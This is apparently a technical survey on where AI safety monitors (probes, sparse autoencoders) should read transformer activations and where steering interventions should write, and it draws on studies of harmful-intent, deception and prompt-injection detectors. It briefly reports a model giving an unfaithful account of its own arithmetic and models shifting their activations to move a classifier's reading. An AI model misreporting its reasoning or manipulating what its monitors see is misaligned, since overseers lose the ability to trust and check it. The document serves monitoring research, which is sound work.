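# Where in a transformer safety monitors should read and where interventions should write

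## The places in a transformer where activations can be read or changed

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. Almost all large language models are transformers, a design from 2017. To make a prediction, a transformer computes many intermediate vectors, called activations. The software that runs the model can copy these vectors, and it can also overwrite them before the computation continues. A safety monitor checks the copied activations for signs that, for example, a request is harmful or an answer is deceptive. An intervention overwrites activations to change the model's behavior, for example to make it refuse more often or flatter its user less.

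Monitors and interventions each need a site, which is a point in the computation specified by component, layer and token position. "The MLP output of layer 20 at the last token of the user's message" is a site. The component is the easiest of the three to get wrong, because a single layer has several vectors of the same length that contain quite different information.

An overseer has reason to look inside a model because its text can be a poor account of how the model produced it. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) recount an earlier finding about Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model correctly added 36 and 59 using several internal mechanisms, including one that was active for sums near 92, but its explanation described steps it had not taken. Its explanation of a different calculation was accurate, and someone with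 only the text could not have told the two cases apart. This hardly matters for arithmetic, but it would matter if the model's answer were deceptive.

Models can also alter their own activations, so activations are not a tamper-proof record. Li and colleagues put up to 256 labelled example sentences in the prompts of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, and found that the models could shift their activations along the direction that a classifier used to tell moral from immoral sentences. The shift was much smaller when the experimenters fixed the sentence than when the model wrote its own.

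### One layer as two additions

A transformer begins by turning each token into a vector, the token's embedding. The vectors then go through a stack of layers: 26 of them in the smallest model of Google's open Gemma 2 family, 46 in the largest. Each layer has two parts, or sublayers. Attention comes first and the MLP second (the name is short for multilayer perceptron, and many papers write "feed-forward network" instead). Neither part replaces the vector it works from. Each computes a new vector and adds it on. In notation close to that of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, one layer at one token position is

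x_mid = x + a

x_next = x_mid + m

where a is the attention output and m is the MLP output. The vector that all these additions build up is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and layers pass information to one another only through it. In the jargon, a component "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the stream by a matrix, and "writes" to it when it adds its result.

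The table gives the contents of each vector, with a worked example in which every vector has only two numbers. (Real ones are longer. The stream has 2,304 numbers per position in the smallest Gemma 2 model and 4,608 in the largest.)

| Site | Symbol | What it holds at one token position | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream entering the layer | x | The embedding plus everything earlier layers have added | (3, 1) |
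| Attention output | a | Only what this layer's attention adds | (-2, 0) |
| Residual stream between the two parts | x_mid | The running total after attention, from which the MLP works | (1, 1) |
| MLP output | m | Only what this layer's MLP adds | (0, 2) |
| Block output | x_next | The running total after both, which is the next layer's x | (1, 3) |

Suppose the first axis stands for "this request is harmful". The residual stream enters a layer with a value of 3 on this axis, and attention adds -2, leaving 1 at the block output. A monitor at the attention output reads -2, which looks like strong evidence that the request is harmless, while a monitor at the block output reads 1, mild evidence of harm. Both readings are correct, because the attention output contains only what attention has just written and the block output contains the running total.

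Neither number determines the other. The total would also be 1 if x had been (1, 1) and attention had written nothing, and a write of -2 can produce any total, depending on what was there before. Real models do seem to perform this kind of subtraction. Information stays in the stream until a later component writes its negative, and Elhage and colleagues report hints that some attention heads and MLP neurons do this, freeing space that other layers had filled.

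The example is unrealistic in that its a is nearly as large as its x. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the output of any single attention or MLP layer is typically only a small fraction of the stream. New information can therefore be easy to detect in a layer's output but hard to detect in the stream once that output has been added.

### What attention moves and what the MLP computes

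Attention is the only part of a transformer that carries information from one token position to another. An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head does its work in steps. It multiplies the stream at every available position by a matrix to get a value vector for that position. It compares the current position with each of the others to get a set of weights that sum to one. Then it takes the weighted sum of the value vectors. In symbols, the result at position i is

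r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j

where v_j is the value vector from position j and A_ij is the weight on it. In models that generate text, j never exceeds i: a head draws on the current position and earlier ones only. Nothing that a monitor reads at a given token can therefore reflect text that comes after it, and researchers have to decide which positions to use. Some take the last token of the prompt. Li and colleagues averaged over every token of a sentence.

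Some models also limit how far back attention can reach. In Google's Gemma 3, five of every six layers use local attention, which spans 1,024 tokens, and the sixth attends to the whole context (*Gemma 3 Technical Report*, 2025). If a monitor reads the attention output of a local layer, that output contains nothing taken directly from a passage 5,000 tokens back, though an earlier global layer may already have copied some of that passage's information to a nearer position.

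The MLP moves no information between positions. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, specifies that the same network acts on "each position separately and identically", so m at each position depends only on x_mid at that position. But m can still carry information about other tokens, because x_mid already contains what attention has brought in from their positions, in this layer and all the layers before it.

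Each sublayer also contains a site that papers sometimes confuse with the sublayer's output. In attention, this site is the head output, the vector r_i that one head produces before the layer combines its heads. Head outputs are short, 128 or 256 numbers each in Gemma 2. The layer joins them end to end and multiplies the result by an output matrix, W_O, to get a vector as wide as the stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to multiplying each head output by its own slice of W_O and adding the results. Gemma 2 9B has 16 heads of 256 numbers, so its joined head outputs are 4,096 numbers long, while its attention output has 3,584. A classifier fitted to one therefore will not run on the other. Each head's contribution also can't be recovered from the attention output alone, because contributions can cancel when they are added, as when one head contributes 2 along an axis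 and another contributes -2.

Inside the MLP, activations can be read or changed at the neurons. A first matrix expands x_mid to a much longer vector (from 512 numbers to 2,048 in the original transformer), and a nonlinear function acts on each number separately to give the neuron activations. A second matrix maps these back to the width of the stream, producing the MLP output, m. *Which the Eye Fears* (2026) describes the gated version that many current models use, in which the layer applies two input matrices instead of one, multiplies their results number by number, and then applies a single output matrix. In both versions, m is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one per neuron, with the neuron activations as the weights.

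Neurons and the residual stream also differ in what a single coordinate can mean. Ferrando and colleagues argue that individual neurons are more likely to be meaningful on their own because the nonlinear function treats each one separately. The residual stream has no preferred axes, since rotating it and every matrix that touches it to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. There is therefore no reason to expect any single coordinate of the stream to stand for anything, so tools that work on the stream look for directions, which usually combine many coordinates.

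### Normalisation, and two vectors with one name

The two additions leave out a step. Before a sublayer reads from the stream, most models rescale what it reads. The common method now is RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, γ:

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / RMS(x), with RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²) / d)

Here d is the length of the vector and ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the vector's mean first and adds a learned shift at the end, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains.

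When a model normalises only the inputs of its sublayers ("pre-norm", as in Llama 3), the equations above hold exactly, because each sublayer gets a rescaled copy and the stream itself is unchanged. With a gain of 1, the block output (1, 3) reaches the next layer's attention as roughly (0.45, 1.34), and so would (10, 30). The next layer therefore responds to the stream's proportions, while a classifier fitted to the raw stream also responds to its size, which changes a lot with depth. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Peri-LN* that the stream's variance in pre-norm models of 1.5 billion parameters grew exponentially from layer to layer once training was under way. A threshold set at layer 10 therefore can't be used to predict the right threshold at layer 30.

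The original transformer normalised the total after each addition, so the total was not a plain running sum. Designers have since largely dropped this practice.

A third arrangement matters more for anyone choosing a site. Google DeepMind's technical report *Gemma 2* (2024) states that the model applies RMSNorm to both the input and the output of each attention and feed-forward layer. Gemma 3 keeps both, and *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) refers to its "post-attention and post-MLP RMSNorms". OLMo 2, another open model, also normalises sublayer outputs. In these models the first addition becomes

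x_mid = x + RMSNorm(a_raw)

and "attention output" could mean a_raw or the normalised vector. They can differ a good deal. If a_raw is (-2, 0) and the gain is 1, the vector that the layer adds is about (-1.41, 0), and x_mid comes to (1.59, 1) where it was (1, 1) before. If a_raw is (-20, 0), the added vector is still (-1.41, 0). Someone reading a_raw would see a tenfold difference that never reaches the rest of the model. Heads also stop being independent in their effect. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) writes the Gemma 2 update out in full, and the formula divides each head's contribution by the size of all the heads' combined output. A head's mark on the stream thus depends on what the other heads did.

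"Attention output" and "MLP output" are clearest as names for the vectors that the layer adds to the residual stream, which in Gemma 2 and 3 are the vectors after the second normalisation. Not all published tools follow this usage. Lieberum and colleagues trained their attention dictionaries for Gemma 2 on the joined head outputs, before W_O and the normalisation, but trained their MLP dictionaries on the MLP output after normalisation. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, made the same choice for Gemma 3. On Google's download page, *gemma scope 2 4b it*, the folders covering every layer are named `resid_post_all`, `attn_out_all` and `mlp_out_all`, and these names don't show that `attn_out` is a vector from two steps before the addition. The only safe course is to check in the code where a tool reads its vector.

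### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering vectors

A linear probe is a small classifier trained on activations to detect a property. It multiplies an activation x by a learned weight vector w, adds a constant b, and squashes the result to a probability:

P(property present) = 1 / (1 + e^-(w·x + b))

This is ordinary logistic regression, and the model under study stays unchanged. The usual score for a probe is AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, trained probes at every layer of Llama3-8B to detect whether a document in the prompt contradicted what the model had memorised. They put separate probes on the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output. All three kinds improved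 up to about the 14th layer. After that, the probes on the two sublayer outputs became markedly less accurate than those on the stream, which is what one would expect if the later layers had stopped writing about the conflict while the running total still held it. (A good probe score shows that the information is there to be read. Whether the model uses it is a separate matter.)

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a learned dictionary that rebuilds an activation from a few active features out of many thousands. Unlike a probe, it doesn't need labelled examples of a property chosen in advance. An encoder turns the activation x into a list of feature strengths, f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), where the function σ sets most of them to zero. A decoder then adds up one direction per active feature to approximate x, giving x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec. Training penalises the squared difference between x and x̂, and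 in the Gemma Scope dictionaries it also penalises the number of active features. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives the usual reason for using SAEs, which is that single neurons tend to be active in unrelated contexts, perhaps because models pack more features into a layer than it has dimensions. A much larger dictionary might separate those features. McDougall and colleagues offer dictionaries of about 16,000 to a million features, trained to have between 10 and 150 active at a time. A monitor can track the strength of one feature, and an intervention can use the same feature's decoder direction.

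Steering means changing activations while the model runs to change its behaviour. The simplest form adds a fixed vector v at a chosen site, scaled by a strength α, so that x becomes x + αv. A common choice for v is the difference-of-means direction, which is the average activation with a behaviour minus the average activation without it. Computing it requires two sets of prompts (for instance, ones the model refuses and ones it answers) but no training. A decoder direction from a sparse autoencoder also works.

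Ablation instead removes a whole component, such as one attention head, or only the part of an activation that lies along a direction. To remove the part along a direction u of length 1, it replaces x with x - (x·u)u. The site matters here, as it does for reading. In the pre-norm version of the worked example, ablating the first axis at the block output turns (1, 3) into (0, 3). Ablating the same axis at the attention output removes the write of -2. If the MLP's output stays the same, the block output is then (3, 3), which has more of the signal than the original (1, 3).

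## Choosing where a probe should read

Training a probe at each of these sites and comparing the results may not show which site is best, because two probes rarely differ in their site alone. One may have had more layers to pick from, a better-scaled input, or an easier rule for combining tokens. Past practice doesn't settle the choice either, because earlier detectors of false answers read from different sites. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) reports that Inference-Time Intervention reads head outputs, while SAPLMA and HaloScope read block outputs.

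### What to hold fixed

A fair comparison goes roughly as follows.

1. Run each text through the model once and save the activations at every candidate site, so that all probes get the same examples, labels and token positions.
2. Split the data by conversation, never by token, and set aside at least one whole dataset from a different source.
3. Rescale the activations at each site, using averages and spreads from the training data only.
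4. Give every site the same regularisation (the penalty on large weights that keeps a probe from fitting noise), or the same number of tries at tuning it.
5. Choose the layer, the head and the rule for combining tokens on the training data.
6. Score the chosen probe at each site once on the data set aside, with an interval for the difference between sites.

Scaling the activations (step 3) can decide the result. Logistic regression usually penalises the sum of the squared weights. If activations at one site are a tenth the size of those at another, a probe there needs weights ten times as large to give the same output, and its penalty is a hundred times as large. An attention output is usually much smaller than the residual stream it joins, so an unscaled comparison puts a probe there at a disadvantage. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which uses linear probes for sabotage and deception, divides each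 layer's residual stream by its root-mean-square norm over 512 training examples. *HalluTracer* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) standardises each coordinate separately before fitting its truthfulness probes.

The examples and labels need as much care as the activations. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) studied probes for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a document or web page that the model has to process. On the standard tests, a classifier given only text lengths and the position in the conversation reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98. Comparing sites on such data mostly shows which site encodes length best. Kale and Vishwanath then added matched negatives to the training data, using the same conversations without the injection and harmless text formatted like an injection. Across six models, false alarms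 on the injection-free conversations fell from 41–80% to 4–27%.

Testing probes on out-of-distribution data catches some of what matching misses. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) trained detectors of prompt attacks on all but one dataset and tested them on the one left out. Probes built on sparse-autoencoder features scored about 8 percentage points lower on jailbreak data (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) than in ordinary cross-validation, where training and test examples share a source. The out-of-distribution set has to stay out of the selection, because using it to pick a layer makes it a second validation set.

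### The advantage of having many heads to choose from

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, which makes 1,024 places for a head probe. Suppose that every one of them has a true accuracy of 0.70, and that the validation set has 100 examples. Each measured accuracy then has a standard error of

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 100) ≈ 0.046

The largest of 1,024 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, a little over 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. The "best" head will therefore appear to score about 0.85, but on fresh data it will score 0.70 like all the others.

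Choosing the best of 32 residual-stream layers also inflates the winner's score, but only by about 2.1 standard errors, to 0.79. Comparing the best head with the best layer would therefore show heads ahead by about five points when there is no real difference.

Real heads are not independent, which reduces the inflation. Guo and colleagues found that the outputs of head probes within a layer had average correlations of 0.65 to 0.75 in three models. If all 1,024 measured accuracies had a correlation of 0.75 with one another, the inflation would fall from 15 points to about 7. A larger validation set also reduces it. With 1,000 examples, the inflation would be less than 5 points even if the heads were independent.

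The reliable fix is to choose where the probe reads using only the training data, then test that choice on separate data. Guo and colleagues did this and found that the search helped little. Their detector averages one head probe from each layer. When they drew the heads at random instead of taking the top-ranked ones, AUROC fell by at most 0.7 points across nine combinations of model and dataset. The best single layer also varied with the training split. For Qwen2.5-7B on one set of true and false statements, it was different in each of the five splits.

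Unequal searches can also tilt a comparison between methods. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports hidden-state probes at the best of all blocks, but a detector based on attention entropy (how widely a head spreads its attention) at the best of only three. The probes came out ahead, and some of that lead may come from the larger choice. (A more flexible probe made almost no difference there. Small neural networks stayed within 0.01 AUROC of linear probes in all twelve combinations of model and dataset.)

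### Why distance between class means is a poor guide

One shortcut is to measure how far apart the two classes lie at each site without training a probe there. A common measure is the cosine distance between the class means, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 2 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

If harmful prompts have a mean activation of (10, 0.5) and harmless prompts have a mean of (10, -0.5), the cosine of the angle between the means is (100 - 0.25) / (100 + 0.25), so the cosine distance is about 0.005. Subtracting the shared 10 from the first coordinate changes the means to (0, 0.5) and (0, -0.5), and the cosine distance rises to 2, its maximum. The classes are still just as separable as before. A linear classifier that thresholds the second coordinate at zero gives the same answers in both cases.

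This matters for comparing sites because much of the residual stream's content may be common to both classes, while a sublayer output may have a smaller shared part. The sublayer output's class means can then look far more separate without giving a monitor any extra information.

The measure also ignores how widely individual examples scatter around their class mean. Guo and colleagues use a formula that includes the scatter. Take a probe's scores, let d be the gap between the two class averages, and let s² be the average of the two within-class variances. If the difference between a random score from each class follows a normal distribution, then

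AUROC = Φ((d / s) / √2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. In the example d is 1. With s = 0.5 the AUROC is 0.92, and with s = 2 it is only 0.64. The shared 10 makes no difference to either figure, and the scatter makes no difference to the cosine distance.

The same caution applies to adding up each layer's contribution to a signal. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) examined a direction in the residual stream that separated invented entities from real ones. The gap along that direction is exactly the sum of what each layer wrote, with MLP outputs supplying 42.3 units and attention outputs 7.5. This is good evidence about which components produced the gap, but it doesn't show that a probe on MLP outputs would do better, because a component can write both a large gap and a lot of scatter.

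### Attention output against residual stream for 55 kinds of harm

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) compared linear probes at two sites in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the attention output and the residual stream. They used 55 categories of harmful request, such as employment scams and racial hate, with 10 prompts each. At each site, they trained a probe for every category and layer to tell that category's prompts from 10 harmless ones, using activations at all tokens.

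| Measure | Attention output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Mean test accuracy | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Mean out-of-distribution accuracy | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Best safety score after an intervention | 1.00 | 0.94 |

The one-point gap in test accuracy is too small to interpret. Shah and colleagues held out 10% of the data for testing. If they split it by prompt, each probe was tested on only about two prompts. If they split it by token, tokens from the same prompt appeared in both the training and test sets, which made the test too easy. Averaging over many probes helps less than it seems, because every probe shares the same 10 harmless prompts.

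The out-of-distribution test used 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and a prompt counted as flagged if any of the 55 probes flagged it. With 200 prompts, the accuracies of 0.65 for the attention output and 0.60 for the stream each have a standard error of about 0.034. If the two are treated as independent, their difference of 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.048, and its 95% interval runs from 0.14 in favour of the attention output to 0.04 in favour of the stream. A prompt-by-prompt comparison could narrow this interval, but averaging over layers can't narrow it much because every layer was tested on the same 200 prompts.

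The stream probes classified most of the mathematics correctly but missed many of the harmful requests. Either missing information or a badly placed threshold would produce this pattern, and accuracy at a fixed threshold also can't distinguish between them. AUROC would have, because it doesn't depend on a single threshold.

The safety scores come from 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, judged by another model, Llama Guard 3. Here chance alone would not readily produce the gap. The two versions of the model disagreed on six prompts, all in the same direction, which would happen with probability 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03, if the sites were equally good. But each score is the best from several interventions and strengths, and the two come from different kinds of intervention. Steering at the attention output scored 1.00. On the residual stream, ablating all 55 directions scored 0.94, while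 steering peaked at about 0.92. The model already scored 0.89 without any intervention. Shah and colleagues also chose the layers to steer by out-of-distribution probe accuracy, which assumes that a good layer to read is a good layer to change.

Test AUROC averaged about 0.97 at the attention output and 0.88 on the stream. Some stream probes scored as low as 0.37, even on data like their own training data. Missing information would give a score near chance, about 0.5, so scores this low suggest failed fits or tiny test sets. The experiment supports including the attention output among the candidate places to read, but little beyond that.

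### Harmful intent, false statements and prompt injection

Later comparisons cover more models and data. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) compared all three main sites for detecting harmful intent in conversations about biological and chemical weapons. Guo and colleagues compared selected head outputs with the residual stream for predicting whether a statement is true. *Probabilistic distances-based hallucination detection in LLMs with RAG* (2025) made a similar comparison for answers based on retrieved documents. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) tested PIShield against Attention Tracker for detecting prompt injection. PIShield is a probe on the residual stream at the prompt's last token, while Attention Tracker reads the attention weights and scores how far attention in selected heads has shifted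 away from the user's instruction.

| Source | Models | Sites | Test data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Attention output, stream | HarmBench and GSM8K | Accuracy 0.65 and 0.60 |
| He and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma 2 9B | Attention output, stream | Biological weapons | Attention ahead by 1.5, 3.0 and 2.4 points of log-space AUROC |
| He and colleagues | The same three | MLP output, stream | Chemical weapons | MLP ahead by 12, 6.6 and 10.9 points |
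| Guo and colleagues | Five models, 7B to 32B | Best head per layer, stream | HaluEval2, TrueFalse | Within 0.005 AUROC |
| Guo and colleagues | The same five | Best head per layer, stream | HELM | Stream ahead by 0.018 to 0.023 |
| *Probabilistic distances* | Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B | Heads, whole layers | SQuAD | Heads ahead by over 0.2 and by 0.1 AUROC |
| Gupta and Tembey | Qwen3.6-35B, Gemma 4 26B | Attention weights, stream | Successful injections | 0.949 and 0.637; 0.887 and 0.821 |
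| Gupta and Tembey | The same two | Attention weights, stream | Failed injections | 0.691 and 0.898; 0.636 and 0.980 |

He et al. give the best evidence that the residual stream can be the wrong default. Their measure, log-space AUROC, counts only false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10% and puts them on a logarithmic scale, so it rewards probes that catch harm with few false alarms. In the chemical domain, the MLP output scored highest in all three models, and its lead was much larger than the variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.3 to 2.6 points. The leads in the biological domain were close in size to that variation. He et al. write that the residual stream consistently underperforms, but their figures for Llama contain an apparent exception. Attention beat the stream by 1.5 points and beat the MLP by up to 3.5, which would put the MLP about 2 points below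 the stream.

The probes of He and colleagues read every layer at once, joined end to end. A linear probe on the stream can subtract one block's output from the next to get the sum of a layer's attention and MLP outputs, but it can't separate the two. Stream probes may therefore do worse than MLP probes because attention adds noise to the chemical signal. Another possible reason is that training finds the useful direction more easily when each layer's contribution arrives separately and at its own scale. Better scaling of the stream would help only in the second case.

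The chemical result also depends partly on a small test set, because the score is an average over several sets and one has only 50 harmless texts. A single false alarm in that set gives a false-alarm rate of 2%, but the score covers rates from 0.1% up.

For truthfulness, trained probes do as well or slightly better on the residual stream than on attention heads when both use the same average over layers. The stream's lead on HELM is small but appears in all five models. This doesn't contradict He and colleagues, because they read whole attention outputs, while Guo and colleagues read one head per layer. The large lead for heads in *Probabilistic distances* comes from a method that measures the distance between whole sets of activations. That distance counts every coordinate, relevant or not, so a wide vector may well reduce the accuracy of this method more than that of a trained probe, which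 can learn to ignore most coordinates.

In the prompt-injection results, PIShield did better on attacks that failed, and Attention Tracker did better on attacks that worked. The gaps are far larger than sampling error, as each test had 1,000 harmless prompts and at least 569 attacks. Gupta and Tembey suggest that PIShield responds to signs that an injection is present, which are strongest when the attack is blatant and the model refuses it. Attention Tracker responds to the model shifting its attention to the injected text, which it must do to follow the injected instructions.

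The site alone doesn't explain this, because another linear probe in the same experiment also read hidden states just before the answer and scored 0.873 on successful attacks against Qwen, where PIShield scored 0.637. That probe had different training data and labels. Gupta and Tembey also cite a separate experiment, BASIS, in which a probe trained to detect injections had an AUROC of only 0.707 when predicting which attacks would succeed, while a probe trained to predict success reached 0.953. Anyone building a monitor for compromised agents should probably get the labels right before choosing the site.

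Work on deception gives less evidence about which component a probe should read. The probes in *Telling FIBS* and *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) read only the residual stream, so their scores can't be used to compare components.

### Depth

Probe scores usually vary with depth, often more than they vary between components. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) measured how probe scores for harmful behaviour vary with depth in models with emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code or risky financial advice, makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated topics too. They fine-tuned six copies of the 64-layer Qwen 2.5 32B, each on a different kind of bad data, and had another model rate the answers to 350 questions for harmfulness. At every eighth layer, they averaged the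 block output over each answer's tokens and trained a logistic regression to tell harmful answers from harmless ones.

AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.95. It peaked around layers 32 to 48, half to three quarters of the way through the model, and declined slightly in the last layers. Only every eighth layer was measured, so the peak includes only about three data points and supports a range of depths rather than a particular layer.

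In all 30 pairings of the six models, probes trained on one model also worked above chance on the other, and again worked best between layers 32 and 48. Weckauff and colleagues take this as a sign that the models represent harmful behaviour in a similar way. They may be right, but all six models answered the same 350 questions, so a probe that had only learned which questions tend to draw harmful answers would also transfer.

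How a probe's performance changes with depth depends on the property it predicts. Weckauff and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether the same models would describe themselves as misaligned. These probes scored above 0.9 from layer 8 onwards, with almost no variation. In *NeuroBreak* (2025), the accuracy of probes for harmful content rose from 76% in shallow layers to 93% in later ones. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) tested five depths, from the first layer to the last. In one setting, a linear probe's AUROC rose from 0.59 in the first layer to 0.80 at three quarters of the depth, then fell to 0.74 in the last layer.

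The range from the middle to three-quarters of the model's depth is therefore a sensible place to start, and the last layer is a poor default. Fixing a few depths before seeing any results is safer than sweeping all of them on a small dataset. *Telling FIBS* uses six, at 30%, 42%, 55%, 67%, 80% and 90% of the model's depth. These fractions carry over to models with a different number of layers.

### Token position and pooling

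A conversation may have thousands of tokens and a monitor has to produce one score for it, so it needs a rule for combining them, known as pooling. Let a linear probe give token t the score z_t = w·x_t + b, before any squashing to a probability. The usual rules for T tokens are these:

- Last-token pooling uses only z_T.
- Mean pooling averages all the z_t. For a linear probe this is the same as averaging the activations first, as Weckauff and colleagues did.
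- Softmax pooling takes a weighted average in which token t has a weight proportional to e^(z_t), so high scores count for more.
- Attention pooling also takes a weighted average, but learns a second vector, u, to set the weights. Token t gets a weight proportional to e^(u·x_t).
- Window pooling averages the scores over a short run of consecutive tokens, often 16, and then takes the highest of these averages or a soft version of it.

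(Papers often call the fourth kind an "attention probe". The name refers to the pooling, and such a probe can read any site, including the residual stream.)

In a hypothetical 300-token message, every token scores -1 except for either one alarming word or a 16-token passage, where each token scores 5. Neither the word nor the passage is at the very end.

| Pooling | One alarming word | Passage of 16 tokens |
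|---|---|---|
| Last token | -1 | -1 |
| Mean | -0.98 | -0.68 |
| Softmax | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Highest 16-token window | -0.6 | 5 |

With a threshold at zero, softmax pooling flags both messages, including one that may only mention a pathogen in passing. The window flags only the message with the sustained passage. The mean flags neither, and it gets less sensitive as the harmless text around the passage gets longer.

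Last-token pooling works only if attention has already carried the evidence to the final position. This does happen, as when Guo and colleagues predict truthfulness from the last token of the prompt, but it isn't reliable for long or adversarial text. *Before the Last Token* (2026) examined jailbreaks that final-token safety probes missed. Widening the readout from 64 to 1,024 dimensions raised detection from 72.2% to 78.0% in a Llama model, left it almost unchanged in a Mistral model, and lowered it from 63.6% to 55.7% in OLMo3.

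*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several probe pooling rules for detecting high-stakes conversations. Attention pooling was best on data like the training data, with an AUROC of 0.996. On conversations from a different source, every probe's AUROC fell by 0.20 to 0.28. Mean pooling was best there at 0.774, attention pooling scored 0.755, and the two last-token probes were lowest at about 0.69. Choosing a rule by its score on the original data would therefore have missed the best one for the new source.

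Learned pooling does better elsewhere. In *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection*, attention pooling beat a linear probe by up to 23.1 AUROC points. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026), a learned combination of tokens and layers raised F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms, from 73.5 to 84.5 for detecting toxic chat. The extra weights in learned pooling help when there is enough varied data to fit them.

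How a probe pools activations across tokens can matter more than which component it reads. Reading Gemma 2 at the same site on a set of biology conversations, He et al. got a log-space AUROC of 26.1 with mean pooling, 32.1 with attention pooling and 73.1 with softmax pooling. That 47-point spread is about four times the largest gap they found between sites. On short medical dialogues, mean pooling did better, scoring 100 to softmax's 94.7. Their biological and chemical conversations average about 3,000 tokens, and their everyday high-stakes ones about 300.

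Their own method averages the eight highest-scoring windows of 16 tokens so that no single window decides the result. But the windows overlap, and one token appears in 16 of them, so a single word can raise the scores of all eight. The main protection against an isolated high-scoring word is the averaging inside each window. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), whose probes also detect help with weapons, found that smoothing the scores over neighbouring tokens and then weighting them by softmax worked best.

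Mean, softmax and attention pooling, as He and colleagues use them, need the whole conversation, so they don't suit a monitor that has to stop an answer partway through. Such a monitor can use a window score, which is available at every token.

A probe may also fail to carry over from one position to another within the same layer. *Confidently Deceptive* fitted linear probes to the residual stream at the token just before the model's verdict on whether a response was deceptive, at layer 48 of 64 in a Qwen model and layer 18 of 24 in another. It then tested whether the same directions were active while the models wrote deceptive responses themselves. On matched pairs of responses, the AUROC was 0.66 to 0.69, too low to distinguish these directions from random ones, 5% of which scored above 0.73 in the first model and above 0.82 in the second. A probe fitted where a model judges deception therefore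 needs to be tested again, against random directions, before anyone relies on it where the model writes.

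## How faithfully sparse dictionaries reconstruct each site

The probes in the last section read raw activations. A monitor can instead read the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), with the advantage that a person can look up the texts that activate each feature. But an SAE reconstructs the activations at its site only approximately, and a monitor that reads its features loses whatever the dictionary leaves out. The size of that loss depends on the site and the metric.

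### How training decides what to keep

To train an SAE, researchers run the language model over a large body of text and save the activations at one site. Lieberum and colleagues used 4 to 16 billion tokens for each dictionary in Gemma Scope. Activation sizes differ between layers and sites by orders of magnitude, so they divided the activations at each site by a constant that made the average squared norm (squared length) equal to 1. Training then adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise

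‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

where ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared reconstruction error, ‖f‖₀ is the number of active features, and λ is the price of each active feature. The function σ in their encoder is a JumpReLU, which leaves a feature's strength unchanged above a learned threshold and sets it to zero below. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, used a rule called TopK instead. Their encoder keeps only the 50 strongest features for each activation, and training minimises the squared error alone.

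Both rules exclude weak signals. If a feature's direction is at right angles to those of the other active features, using it at strength a lowers the squared error by a² and raises the penalty by λ, so the total falls only if a² > λ. One group of Gemma Scope dictionaries for the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B uses λ = 0.0006, which gives about 50 active features per token. At that λ, using a feature on a token lowers the total only if the feature accounts for more than 0.06% of the average squared norm. Under TopK, the feature has to be among the 50 strongest. A linear probe has no such minimum and can combine evidence from many directions that are each too weak for the dictionary to keep.

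### Unexplained variance and added loss

Unexplained variance compares the reconstruction error with the error from always guessing the average activation, x̄:

unexplained variance = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

E is an average over tokens. The result is 0 for a perfect dictionary and 1 for one that reconstructs activations no better than the average activation does.

Added loss measures what happens to the model's predictions. The experimenter runs the model twice on the same text, once normally and once with x̂ in place of x at the chosen site, and subtracts:

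added loss = E[−log p(next token), using x̂] − E[−log p(next token), using x]

One of He, Shu and colleagues' dictionaries, for the residual stream at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, increases the model's loss by 0.162. Since e^(−0.162) is about 0.85, the model gives the correct next token about 15% less probability, as a geometric average, than it does with the original activations.

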